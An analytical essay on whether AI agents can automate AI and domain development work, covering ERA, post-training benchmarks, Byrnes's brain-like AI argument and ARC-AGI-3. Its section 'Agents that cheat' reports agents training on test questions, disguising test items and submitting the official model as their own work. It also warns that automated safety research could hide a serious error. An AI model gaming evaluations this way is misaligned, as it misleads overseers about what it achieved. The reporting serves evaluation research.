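Programs based on single methods or pairs of methods succeeded in 35 of 66 cases, compared with 5 of 21 for ideas from the two AI tools. The numbers are small, and people had already filtered the AI tools' proposals. Still, ERA seems to have been much better at improving and combining existing research than at turning new AI proposals into better methods. It would have very little to combine in a field that nobody has worked on, unlike in a field with 300 tools.

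In public health, ERA forecast how many people would go to hospital with COVID-19 in 52 American states and territories. For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, it chose a model using the preceding six weeks of data. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of expert teams coordinated by the US health authorities. The team ran this test after the event, so ERA may have had cleaner data than the expert teams had when forecasting live. ERA also rebuilt eight of the expert teams' models from short public descriptions, and six of its versions beat the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used.

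The third example is GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark with 28 datasets from seven fields. When ERA wrote a separate solution for each dataset, it beat everything on the May 2025 leaderboard, including foundation models built for forecasting. When it wrote a single program for all 28, the result was highly competitive, but the team doesn't report that it beat everything. This fits the automated-development view well. If a machine can tailor a program to each use at little cost, specialised programs may stay worthwhile however general the alternatives become.

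ERA also produced expert-level programs for labelling satellite images, predicting activity in a zebrafish's brain and solving difficult integrals. Aygün and colleagues estimate that ERA cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. They distinguish this from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about theories and causes.

Better language models might make some of this searching unnecessary. The team compared ERA with a simpler approach, in which a model writes 1,000 separate programs and the best is kept. ERA scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five language models and two tasks. The simple approach scored higher only with GPT-5 on the genomics task, by 0.674 to 0.667, and that gap is smaller than the typical variation of about 0.01 between experiments on that task.

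In every field, people had supplied the data and decided what counted as a good result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve, a similar Google system, also needs an expert to define a clear measure of success in advance. So these systems automate much of the work of building a solution, but they start after people have done much of the specifying and testing.

Some developers have tried to automate more of the research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine-learning experiments and searches the literature to check whether they are new. One version starts from human-written code that trains a simple model, while another works without such a template and with much less guidance. But according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, various systems of this kind had relied heavily on people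 to define the workflow for a particular field or to frame the problem to suit the system. If a system needs a new workflow for every field, people still have to do R&D for each one.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can adapt a model to a new job. It uses four small models that have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. An agent receives one of them to post-train, one test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end chip, but no starter code or training data.

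In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding ability of a Google model that initially scored zero. Claude searched the web for training examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test questions, and began training the model on about 203,000 of the rest. The training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished that training, but then the test program crashed because a file was missing. Claude found and downloaded the file, and the model scored 28.7%. A final round of training with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

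The AI agent's work resembled an engineer's working day, including the lost time. It took over nine hours and cost $4.62 for the agent, plus up to about $30 for the chip. At that price, a company could afford to try the same thing for every product it insures.

The results were poor at first but have improved quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) presents a system of several cooperating agents and compares it with newer general agents on the same benchmark. The table gives average scores for the four small models. The official versions were post-trained by the models' own developers. The March column shows Claude Opus 4.6, which was the best agent overall at the time.

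| Test | Before post-training | Best agent, March 2026 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
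| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The early gains are less impressive than they look, because the same models averaged 18.1 with a few examples in the prompt and no training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, and thought getting from 30 to 50 would be harder. The November system is partway between those two scores.

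Comparing the agents with the official versions is unfair in both directions. The official developers used thousands of hours of chip time and teams of experts, but they had to produce one model that was good at everything, while the agents could train a separate model for each test. An insurer might be happy with a model that is good only at claims. For that purpose, the important result is that the agents sometimes beat the official version on a narrow target. In March, one agent trained Google's small model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

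Agents remain furthest behind in creative writing, where another language model has to judge the answers. They are also far behind in competition maths, where answers are easy to check, so whether a program can check the answers doesn't fully explain how well agents do.

### What made the agents better

Better models explain some of the progress. In the November figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2 in an ordinary coding harness, while GPT-5.4 scored 19.0. Better software around the model also helped. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, and 39.0 in the new system, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2.

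That system is designed to correct two bad habits of AI agents. Agents tended to choose a familiar training method, usually supervised fine-tuning, and then spend the rest of the day adjusting its details. The new system first consults a library of more than 300 research papers and lists promising methods. Agents also tended to change the training data and the settings in the same experiment, so nobody could tell which change had helped. The new system changes one component at a time, and a separate agent compares the results. In tests on the smallest model, the average score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the library, and to 34.2 without the single-change rule.

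These are the developers' own results, and they still involved some preparation for particular fields. The team filled its library with papers on seven areas that closely match the benchmark's tests, including mathematics, health care, programming and writing. An insurer would need a library on settling claims, which would be harder to fill.

Agents can make some of the missing training data themselves. In March, GLM-4.7 averaged 7.5 on this benchmark, exactly what the models had scored before training. According to *TrainExplorer*, GLM-4.7 scored 33.4 with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent generate training examples, study the trained model's mistakes and generate better examples. The two runs probably differed in other ways, so ANDES may not account for the whole improvement. But the experiment suggests that a shortage of ready-made examples is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, at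 least for subjects that language models already know well.

Other researchers want to train agents to be better developers. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a scalable source of practice tasks in post-training. Agents attempt the tasks, and the records of their attempts become training data that can teach a model the skill directly. Training environments for building AI are easier to produce than those for claims handling, because a developer can combine an existing model with an existing test and set a time limit.

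### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking is a problem with these agents too. Rank and colleagues told their agents not to train on the test questions, and the agents' notes showed they had registered the rule. The team later used a language model to audit a wider range of agents and found 23 apparent violations by five of them.

Some agents cheated crudely. One loaded the science questions straight into its training data and repeated them ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the names of functions in coding questions but otherwise left the questions and answers unchanged. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with an outside OpenAI model, then did so several hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the limited amount of text it could process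 at once.

Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March but also had the most flags for cheating, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, so ability alone can't explain the difference. The cheating that the auditor caught didn't inflate the published averages, because flagged runs received the score of the untrained model.

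The experiment's organisers had advantages that an ordinary business would lack. They knew the correct answers, could read every line of the agents' code and had a good idea of what cheating would look like. An insurer that asked an agent to reduce complaints might get a system that does so by paying every inflated invoice.

### Ten known faults and one unknown

In one recent study, AI agents did better at development work than experienced researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents on ten known faults of language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each fault on several public tests at once, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests.

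The best automated methods beat the researchers' methods. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. Google's ERA, by contrast, did best with published human methods. This may be because published methods have usually been through years of trial and correction, while these researchers had a day at most.

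The comparison somewhat favours the AI systems, because the researchers had only one attempt at producing a method and the study compared their work with the strongest of the automated methods. A researcher with a month to test and revise might have done better, but that may not matter to a company that has to pay for the month.

The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because public tests for these faults already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the job of establishing that a new, more capable AI system will be safe, for which there is no such test. Some of the necessary research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. The paper argues that automated researchers, even entirely honest ones, could produce a convincing body of work containing a serious mistake that neither people nor other AI systems would notice. Everybody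 would then be wrongly confident that the new system was safe.

Both projects are AI safety research, and the same agents could work on either. They would have a good chance of succeeding at the first because someone had already worked out how to measure success.

### From hospital forecasts to insurance claims

The loop needs a score that people can trust, quick trials and enough data to learn from. Much AI research has all three. There are hundreds of public tests, a trial on a small model takes a few hours, and the internet is full of code and text.

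Forecasting hospital admissions is similar. Hospitals report how many patients they admitted, so forecasts can be checked within weeks. Every state has several years of records, and a computer can score a new forecasting program on last year's figures almost at once, without putting patients at risk. These conditions allowed ERA to compete with the experts once language models could write good code.

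Settling burst-pipe claims offers less of each. No program can directly score how fair a settlement is, so the insurer might count complaints instead. But many customers who lose money unfairly never complain, and the insurer would count them as satisfied.

An insurer can cheaply test a new system on old claim files, but those files record only what adjusters decided and how customers reacted. If the system would have refused an item that the adjuster paid, the file can't show how the customer would have reacted. To find that out, the insurer has to try the system on new claims.

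This can take a lot of claims. Suppose 5% of settlements lead to a complaint and a better version of the system would reduce that to 4%. By the usual statistical standards, the insurer needs about 6,700 claims under each version to detect the difference reliably. If it tested 500 versions this way, as ERA might for a forecasting problem, it would need about 3.4 million claims. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would take about 34 years to receive that many.

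An automated AI researcher could reduce the problem. It might invent a training method that learns from fewer examples, or build simulated customers to weed out the worst versions. An AI system could also interview adjusters about the reasons they never wrote down. If AI research speeds up further AI research, such improvements could come quickly. But they wouldn't make real customers complain sooner or get a rival insurer to share its files. Someone would also need evidence about real customers to check that the simulated ones resembled them.

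Human developers face the same limits and still get claims systems to work. They talk to the adjusters, think about what could go wrong and try a handful of versions that seem promising, rather than testing 500 on the public. Nubank greatly improved its card-delivery agent in ten variants. An AI system doing the development could work the same way, but it would need good judgement about which few versions to try. ERA's results are little evidence of whether AI has that judgement, because ERA could try hundreds of versions that failed.

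## Could one design learn any job with no development work at all?

People learn jobs from far less data than today's development agents need. A new claims adjuster reads the manual, sits beside a colleague for a few weeks and asks questions, then starts work without anyone preparing 6,700 test claims for her. In Steven Byrnes's single-design view, a future kind of AI will learn jobs in much the same way.

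### From one brain to one AI

Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies how an AI that works like a human brain might behave. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* runs roughly like this:

1. People with one brain design, which has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah, invented farming, science, computers and rockets.
2. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for each of these, so people must owe them to a general ability to learn.
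3. That ability comes mainly from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which uses more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere.
4. An algorithm that runs in a brain can also run on a computer.
5. So one AI design could learn any job that people can learn.

The third step matters less than it seems. Byrnes says that readers who doubt it can apply the argument to the whole brain, whose design must still be simple enough to fit in the human genome. He also points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.

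Nobody knows what the algorithm is. By Byrnes's count, the cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. He concludes that a learning algorithm much better than today's exists and that researchers haven't found it yet. He hopes they won't find it soon, because he expects it to be very dangerous.

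Byrnes compares this to a person learning to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot. She tries the controls and gets much better within a few hours, without anyone starting a research project for her. Byrnes says economists expect people to invent good algorithms for robots, while researchers who focus on language models expect AI systems to invent them. He replies that "Future powerful AI will already be a good robotics algorithm!" Somebody would still have to develop the robot's hardware, but he thinks this is a small job because remote-controlled robots are already capable and fairly cheap.

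Such an AI wouldn't know every job in advance. Byrnes expects that if its training had never mentioned cryptocurrency, it would become an expert by reading and trying out code for a day, which at its speed would be like months or years of human study. At the invented insurer, it would start as a trainee.

### Why not language models?

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach this point, no matter what computing power, post-training or harnesses developers add. He thinks their ability comes mostly from imitating human text, which gives them a lot of skill quickly but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. He notes that deaf children created Nicaraguan Sign Language when they had no grammatical language to copy, and says a language model trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammar.

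By February 2026 he had become a little less definite. On the podcast Doom Debates (*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*), he withdrew his earlier claim that language models would "plateau". Chess programs keep getting better at chess, he said, and language models could likewise keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. But he still expected them to struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet, in books or in the specialised data that AI companies buy.

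He also warned against judging other fields by progress in coding, where AI companies have spent heavily on data and training environments. His warning fits the transfer experiments, in which practice in one field helped most with subjects the internet already covers well. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because companies have only begun to make the same effort in other fields.

The limitation Byrnes stresses most is that a language model can work out a new idea within a session but loses it afterwards unless somebody trains it into the weights. Human knowledge grew because people made ideas permanent and built on them. Byrnes imagines millions of people on a planet for thousands of years, with no outside help, inventing language, science and a world economy, as people in fact did. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for the same time, would do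 anything similar.

A reader of the interview objected that AI companies could copy this process. A million instances of one model could each gather a week's experience, and the company could train the next model on it. Byrnes replied that this has an obvious problem because the model would be training on its own output. Suppose a claims model labels a certain kind of invoice as padded 70% of the time. If it trains on a large random sample of its own answers, about 70% of the examples will have that label, and the model will still apply it about 70% of the time. To improve the model, somebody has to select the better answers. If the model selects them, Byrnes expects some mistakes to get through and the next round of training to make them harder to correct.

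A good answer to Byrnes's worry, from the same discussion, is that agents could run experiments and ask people to review their work, so they would learn from the world as well as from themselves. That should work well in fields where a test can expose a mistake, but the worry is more serious for insurance settlements.

### The restaurant

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw no important difference between AI systems doing the development work and AI systems learning the skill. Either way, some process produces an AI that can do the task, which might be continual learning or training in environments built by other AI systems. If the process is quick and cheap, the commenter argued, it hardly matters which it is. People also have to work out how to learn things, and some go to school for it.

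Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. He said that people who expect language models to lead to AGI usually describe a project in which a laboratory collects a huge number of emails and files from successful restaurant owners and fine-tunes a model on them, or builds a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever learned the trade this way. Such projects can also be slow or expensive, and they may be impossible if nobody has the right data.

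The commenter agreed that the difference was real but didn't expect it to affect how fast AI develops. Even people might do better at hard tasks if they prepared training material for themselves, especially if everyone else could copy what one person learned. Running a restaurant is easy enough that an AGI probably wouldn't need a simulator, but it might use one anyway to improve.

They also disagreed about how to measure learning. The commenter wanted to compare how much people and AI systems learn from the same data. Byrnes finds this misleading because people often do things nobody has done before, so there are no examples to learn from.

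Byrnes conceded that the distinction wouldn't matter much for the speed of AI progress if development projects were always possible, and as quick and cheap as human learning. So the disagreement is mainly about jobs where good data are scarce. To teach a model that a local plumber pads his invoices, a development team might have to find and label several hundred of those invoices, whereas an experienced adjuster can tell a new colleague in one sentence that the plumber charges for rooms he never entered.

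But the restaurant example understates how much time and money human learning takes. Most new owners have eaten in restaurants all their lives, and many have worked in one. They learn the rest with real customers and their own money, and some go bankrupt. This learning is slow, expensive and specific to restaurants, even though nobody calls it development work.

A system that learned like a person would face some of the same limits as an automated development project. If complaints are the only evidence, the insurer still needs thousands of claims to find out whether a change has helped, however clever the learner is. But the system could look for better evidence by phoning the plumber, comparing the photographs with the floor plan, or asking a customer why she accepted a low offer. Byrnes has made a similar point about research, arguing that a person with a week to think of a good AI experiment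 will make much more progress by following promising ideas than by reading randomly chosen papers at one second per word.

Copying further reduces the difference between the two views. Once one instance of Byrnes's AI had learned to handle claims, its owner could copy it for the next insurer. The copy would be very like a finished claims product, and would only have to learn how the new insurer differed from the first.

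Whether a job needs its own development project depends mainly on how much new information a system needs from the world before it can do the job. If it needs a little, and can get it by reading and asking questions, there is no development project in any useful sense. If it needs a large data set or a working simulation, somebody has to produce one, possibly another AI. Many cases fall in between, and in those the views of Byrnes and his critic become hard to tell apart.

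### Is the cortex one learning system?

The idea that the cortex is uniform comes mainly from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he found that cells in a cat's cortex form vertical columns, and that the cells in a column respond to the same kind of touch. In 1978 he proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. On this account, an area handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and would handle sound if it received them from the ears.

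Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested something close to this in ferrets. They operated on newborn animals so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into a relay station that normally carries sound, and the auditory cortex began to receive visual signals. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The researchers later rewired only one side of the brain in other ferrets and trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, using lights that the normal side could see. When shown lights that only the rewired side could see, the ferrets mostly responded as they had been trained to respond to light.

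This is strong evidence that the same piece of cortex can learn very different jobs. But the rewired cortex was less orderly than normal visual cortex, and the animals saw less sharply with it. The ferrets were also rewired as newborns, so the experiments can't show how much an adult brain could change.

Reading provides evidence for both sides. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have made a reading area, so the cortex must learn to read with parts that evolved for something else. Yet a region that specialises in written words develops in nearly the same place in most readers, whatever script they use, probably because its inborn connections make it especially suitable for reading.

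Other evidence counts more directly against the idea that the cortex is uniform. One of its six layers is thick in the main visual area and almost absent in the motor cortex, which controls movement. In monkeys and humans, the main visual area also has about twice as many nerve cells under each square millimetre as most other areas. Genes begin to mark out the areas before the senses provide much input, and researchers have changed the size of areas in mice by altering a single gene. Human newborns already prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces.

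A defender can reply that these may be different settings of one algorithm, much as developers use the same training method for networks of different shapes. That would fit Byrnes's "more or less". But someone building the AI would have to find good settings for vision, movement and language, and evolution had a very long time to do this.

Nicaraguan Sign Language complicates Byrnes's argument because some people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, have treated it as evidence that people have an inborn ability specifically for language. If they are right, an AI with only the cortex's general learning algorithm might not invent a language as the children did. The children's invention shows that human learning involves more than imitation, but it doesn't show how general those other learning abilities are.

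Some readers of *Foom & Doom 1* thought Byrnes was looking in the wrong part of the brain. One suggested that the cortex, roughly like a language model, builds a large predictive model of the world. If so, the important differences might lie in older structures beneath the cortex, which language models lack, and developers could reach AGI by adding something like those structures to a language model. Another cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already found many of the secrets of the cortex.

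Byrnes thinks the other parts of the brain are either irrelevant to language models or already within AI researchers' ability to imitate. If he is wrong, his forecast about language models fails, but the single-design view could still be true. The design would then be developed from today's models, and it might arrive without the sudden break he expects.

### Twenty innovations or one?

Byrnes also guesses that the new design will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. A team of ten could do that much research in three years at most. He contrasts this with a forecast called *AI 2027*, which by his account puts the same step at millions of person-years.

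The guess excludes the work needed to get the first impressive results, which Byrnes expects to be hard. He compares the new design with AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. Building a program that can learn from nothing to play as well as a skilled person takes a lot of work, he says, but it then needs little more than further training to beat everyone. A brain-like AI would also start from nothing, since it couldn't get human-level understanding by imitating text. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that might stop it from surpassing people would probably have stopped it from reaching their level. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 papers on the brain.

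One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued instead that the human brain probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, because evolution works by small changes that each generally have to be useful to spread. Each innovation might be hard to discover. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI as capable as an unskilled worker, or a very capable AI that was too expensive to use, and they would still have to find the rest.

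The genome is large enough to encode twenty innovations. It contains about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold up to about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually, so most of them must come from general rules of growth and from learning, which supports Byrnes. But 750 megabytes is a lot of space for general rules, and even a much smaller program can be very hard to write.

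Another participant replied that people who copy an existing machine may not see the gradual improvement that its developers saw. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may find that it doesn't work until the last part is in place. The commenter who proposed the twenty innovations had conceded that one of them might provide most of the benefit. Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well. He thinks it would look unimpressive until then because language models would be better at everything it could do.

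Greenblatt, who expects slower progress, gave language models as a counterexample. A guide of about thirty pages could explain much of how they work, he wrote, but it took many years of research to turn the central idea into the models of 2025. He also expects the first versions of a new design to need far more computing power than a brain, perhaps a thousand times as much, and to become efficient only gradually. In the meantime, developers could combine them with language models and use the combination. Go and chess programs also took years to get from the level of ordinary players to beating the best.

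The amount of work left when the AI becomes impressive depends heavily on how many innovations are still missing. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have found fifteen of the twenty by then, and that each of the other five takes ten people three years. Those five would take 150 person-years, which is five times Byrnes's upper guess but still very little compared with millions of person-years.

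The evidence for a figure as low as 30 is thin. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and a clear definition of winning, so we may learn little from its quick improvement about a system that has to learn about the world. But these objections concern when the design will arrive and how suddenly, because researchers could still end up with one design that learns any job whether they need twenty innovations or two hundred.

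### School and the help of other people

The comparison with the brain also leaves out how much people learn before they start a job. A new insurance adjuster has had at least twelve years of school, and she knows how water runs through a house and why customers sometimes exaggerate. Most of this is useful in many jobs, so it resembles a model's pretraining more than a development project for one field.

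Some jobs require much more specialised preparation. An American surgeon normally spends four years at medical school and at least five more training in a hospital. Medical schools have spent generations working out what to teach and in what order, which is much like the domain-specific R&D that AI developers do when they build a training environment. Surgeons have the same kind of brain as everyone else, but they still need other people to have done this work.

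Byrnes can answer that people wrote the courses themselves, starting with no textbooks. That is true, and it shows that the brain's design is enough in the very long run. But the oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people with much the same brains grew no crops for roughly 96% of that time. Although the climate may explain part of the delay, the other inventions on Byrnes's list also depended on centuries of accumulated knowledge and on many people working together.

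An AI wouldn't have to wait that long, because it could read what people have already written. It could also study faster. At a hundred times human speed, the surgeon's nine years would take about 33 days. This works for textbooks and simulated operations, but patients would heal no faster, so the AI would still have to wait to find out which operations had succeeded. Many copies could operate at once and share their experience, but hospitals might reasonably refuse to let them practise on thousands of patients.

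People also specialise because learning takes time. The same brain design produces surgeons and plumbers, but few people are good at both. So an economy run by one AI design could still contain millions of specialists, and finding separate AI systems for surgery and plumbing wouldn't be enough to refute Byrnes's view. We would have to know whether somebody built each system for its job or copies of one system learned different jobs.

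### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Critics of general intelligence sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to rule out a learning algorithm that is good at everything. David Wolpert published the best-known theorems on learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved similar ones for optimisation in 1997.

Suppose the insurer describes each claim by three yes-or-no facts: whether the bill is unusually high, whether the customer sent photographs, and whether the insurer has dealt with the plumber before. This gives 2³ = 8 kinds of claim, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling each kind as honest or padded. The insurer has learned the correct label for seven kinds and wants to predict the eighth. Only two of the 256 rules match all seven known labels, and they give opposite labels for the eighth kind. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, these two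 are equally likely now, so any method of prediction has a 50% chance of being right.

The theorems extend this to learning problems of any size. If we give every possible rule equal weight, all learning algorithms do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

Real jobs are not a random sample of all possible rules. With twenty yes-or-no facts about each claim, there are about a million kinds of claim, and the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. In nearly all of these rules, the labels follow no pattern, so an adjuster who had memorised every label but one would still have to guess the last. Nobody could write a manual for such a job or learn it. Real jobs have patterns that people can learn, and they take place in one physical world, where similar causes usually have similar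 effects. The theorems allow a single algorithm to be good at all of these jobs, and the human brain is at least a rough example of one.

But the theorems also show that every learner needs assumptions about what the world is like, which helps the case for specialisation. A system whose assumptions closely fit one field can learn that field from fewer examples. AlphaFold 2, for example, has built-in geometry that a more general system would have to learn from data, and biologists have measured the structures of only a limited number of proteins.

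### A case for specialised AI

In a 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors argue more broadly that AGI is a poor goal, partly because human intelligence isn't truly general. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long said that people are specialised for the tasks that matter to them and don't notice how many others they are bad at. The paper proposes aiming instead for systems that can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also do useful things people can't.

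Goldfeder and his co-authors disagree with Byrnes less than their paper's title suggests. Byrnes's view requires only that one design can learn the jobs people do, not that people are good at every conceivable task. Goldfeder and his co-authors also care about how well a system can learn something new, and they could accept an AI that became a specialist by learning. They and Byrnes differ more over whether one design would be the best choice for everything. A system that has to be ready for any job may use more data or computing power than one built for a particular job, and a company with millions of claims to process will care about the cost of each.

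Weather forecasting suggests a further problem for Byrnes, because no person could do GraphCast's job by studying the weather data it uses. To get good forecasts, people collected measurements and wrote special software, and an AI that learned like a person would probably do the same. It would be using its general ability to carry out a development project, as people who hold the automated-development view expect. So even if Byrnes is right about how future AI learns, fields where the best method is to build a specialised tool would still need some development work. His claim that nobody will need to do such work is most plausible for jobs that people now learn to do themselves, such as claims handling.

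### Content or architecture?

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued about a similar question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The question was whether a small team could build an AI that quickly overtook the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about where ability comes from.

Hanson thought it came mostly from *content*, the large stock of knowledge and methods people have accumulated about particular things. He thought a better *architecture*, the general design of a mind, would help, but he expected no single insight about architecture to replace all that content. He had some sympathy for Cyc, a long-running project in which people entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. If he was right, many organisations would have to build up useful content over a long time, often trading it with one another, and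 a small team with a clever design would start far behind.

Yudkowsky replied that a good enough architecture can acquire knowledge for itself. Human and chimpanzee brains have much in common, but only humans built science and industry, so a fairly small change in design can greatly affect how much a species learns. He also doubted that AI systems could easily trade what they knew, because each might store its knowledge in a form the others couldn't use.

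In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky considered this evidence for his side, since one fairly simple architecture had quickly made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary. Hanson replied that success at one board game is weak evidence of how many tools an AI would need for everything else.

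Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In Yudkowsky's favour, the models use a fairly simple architecture and learned about law, plumbing and much else from raw text, so nobody had to enter the facts by hand as in Cyc. But they needed a vast amount of existing human writing. In the Doom Debates interview, Byrnes put it at tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. Laboratories have since paid experts for more, field by field, much as Hanson would have expected.

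Byrnes's view is close to Yudkowsky's, but he doesn't think language models are a fair test of it, because he expects the important architecture to learn differently. Any architecture would still have to learn facts specific to the job, such as that a particular plumber charges for rooms he never entered. A brain-like AI might learn this from one conversation with an adjuster, but an AI that needs 500 labelled invoices to learn it still needs a development project.

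## How well do current systems learn tasks they were not trained for?

The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed measuring intelligence by how much experience a system needs to learn something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he calls this *skill-acquisition efficiency*. Skill alone can mislead, because a developer can get a great deal of it by adding training data or programming in knowledge by hand. Chollet therefore counts both against the system. In very simplified form, its efficiency on a task is:

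efficiency = skill × difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two AI systems settle burst-pipe claims equally well, and both began with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One learned the job from 30 more units of experience and the other from 480. The first is ten times as efficient because it used 50 units in total, while the second used 500.

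Nobody can count these units for a language model that has read much of the internet. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, also expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to learning efficiency, and one speaker asks what "efficiency" is supposed to mean. Chollet's practical solution is to set tasks where earlier knowledge should be of little help and count how much experience a system needs.

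### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released its third test of this kind in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as 135 small computer games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

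The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private. It designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and different from them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them completed. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

An AI system's score on each level is the number of actions a typical successful human player needs divided by the number the AI needs, squared. If the player needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. An AI can therefore finish three of the five levels and still score only 10% for the game, if it takes twice as many actions as people on those levels and then gets stuck.

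The table shows how leading models scored on private games in the standard harness, the simple software that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
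| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The first figure has been revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch, when the scoring compared it with the second-best of ten players. In April the foundation began comparing systems with a more typical player. The effect of this change is small compared with the rise of more than 60 percentage points in six months.

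ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving coloured mechanisms in sequence. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it now usually needs about as many actions as a person does. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more, even when they could finish a game.

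### The same model with a better memory

ARC Prize ran Astra in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory. Astra scored 99.9% in this harness and, at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

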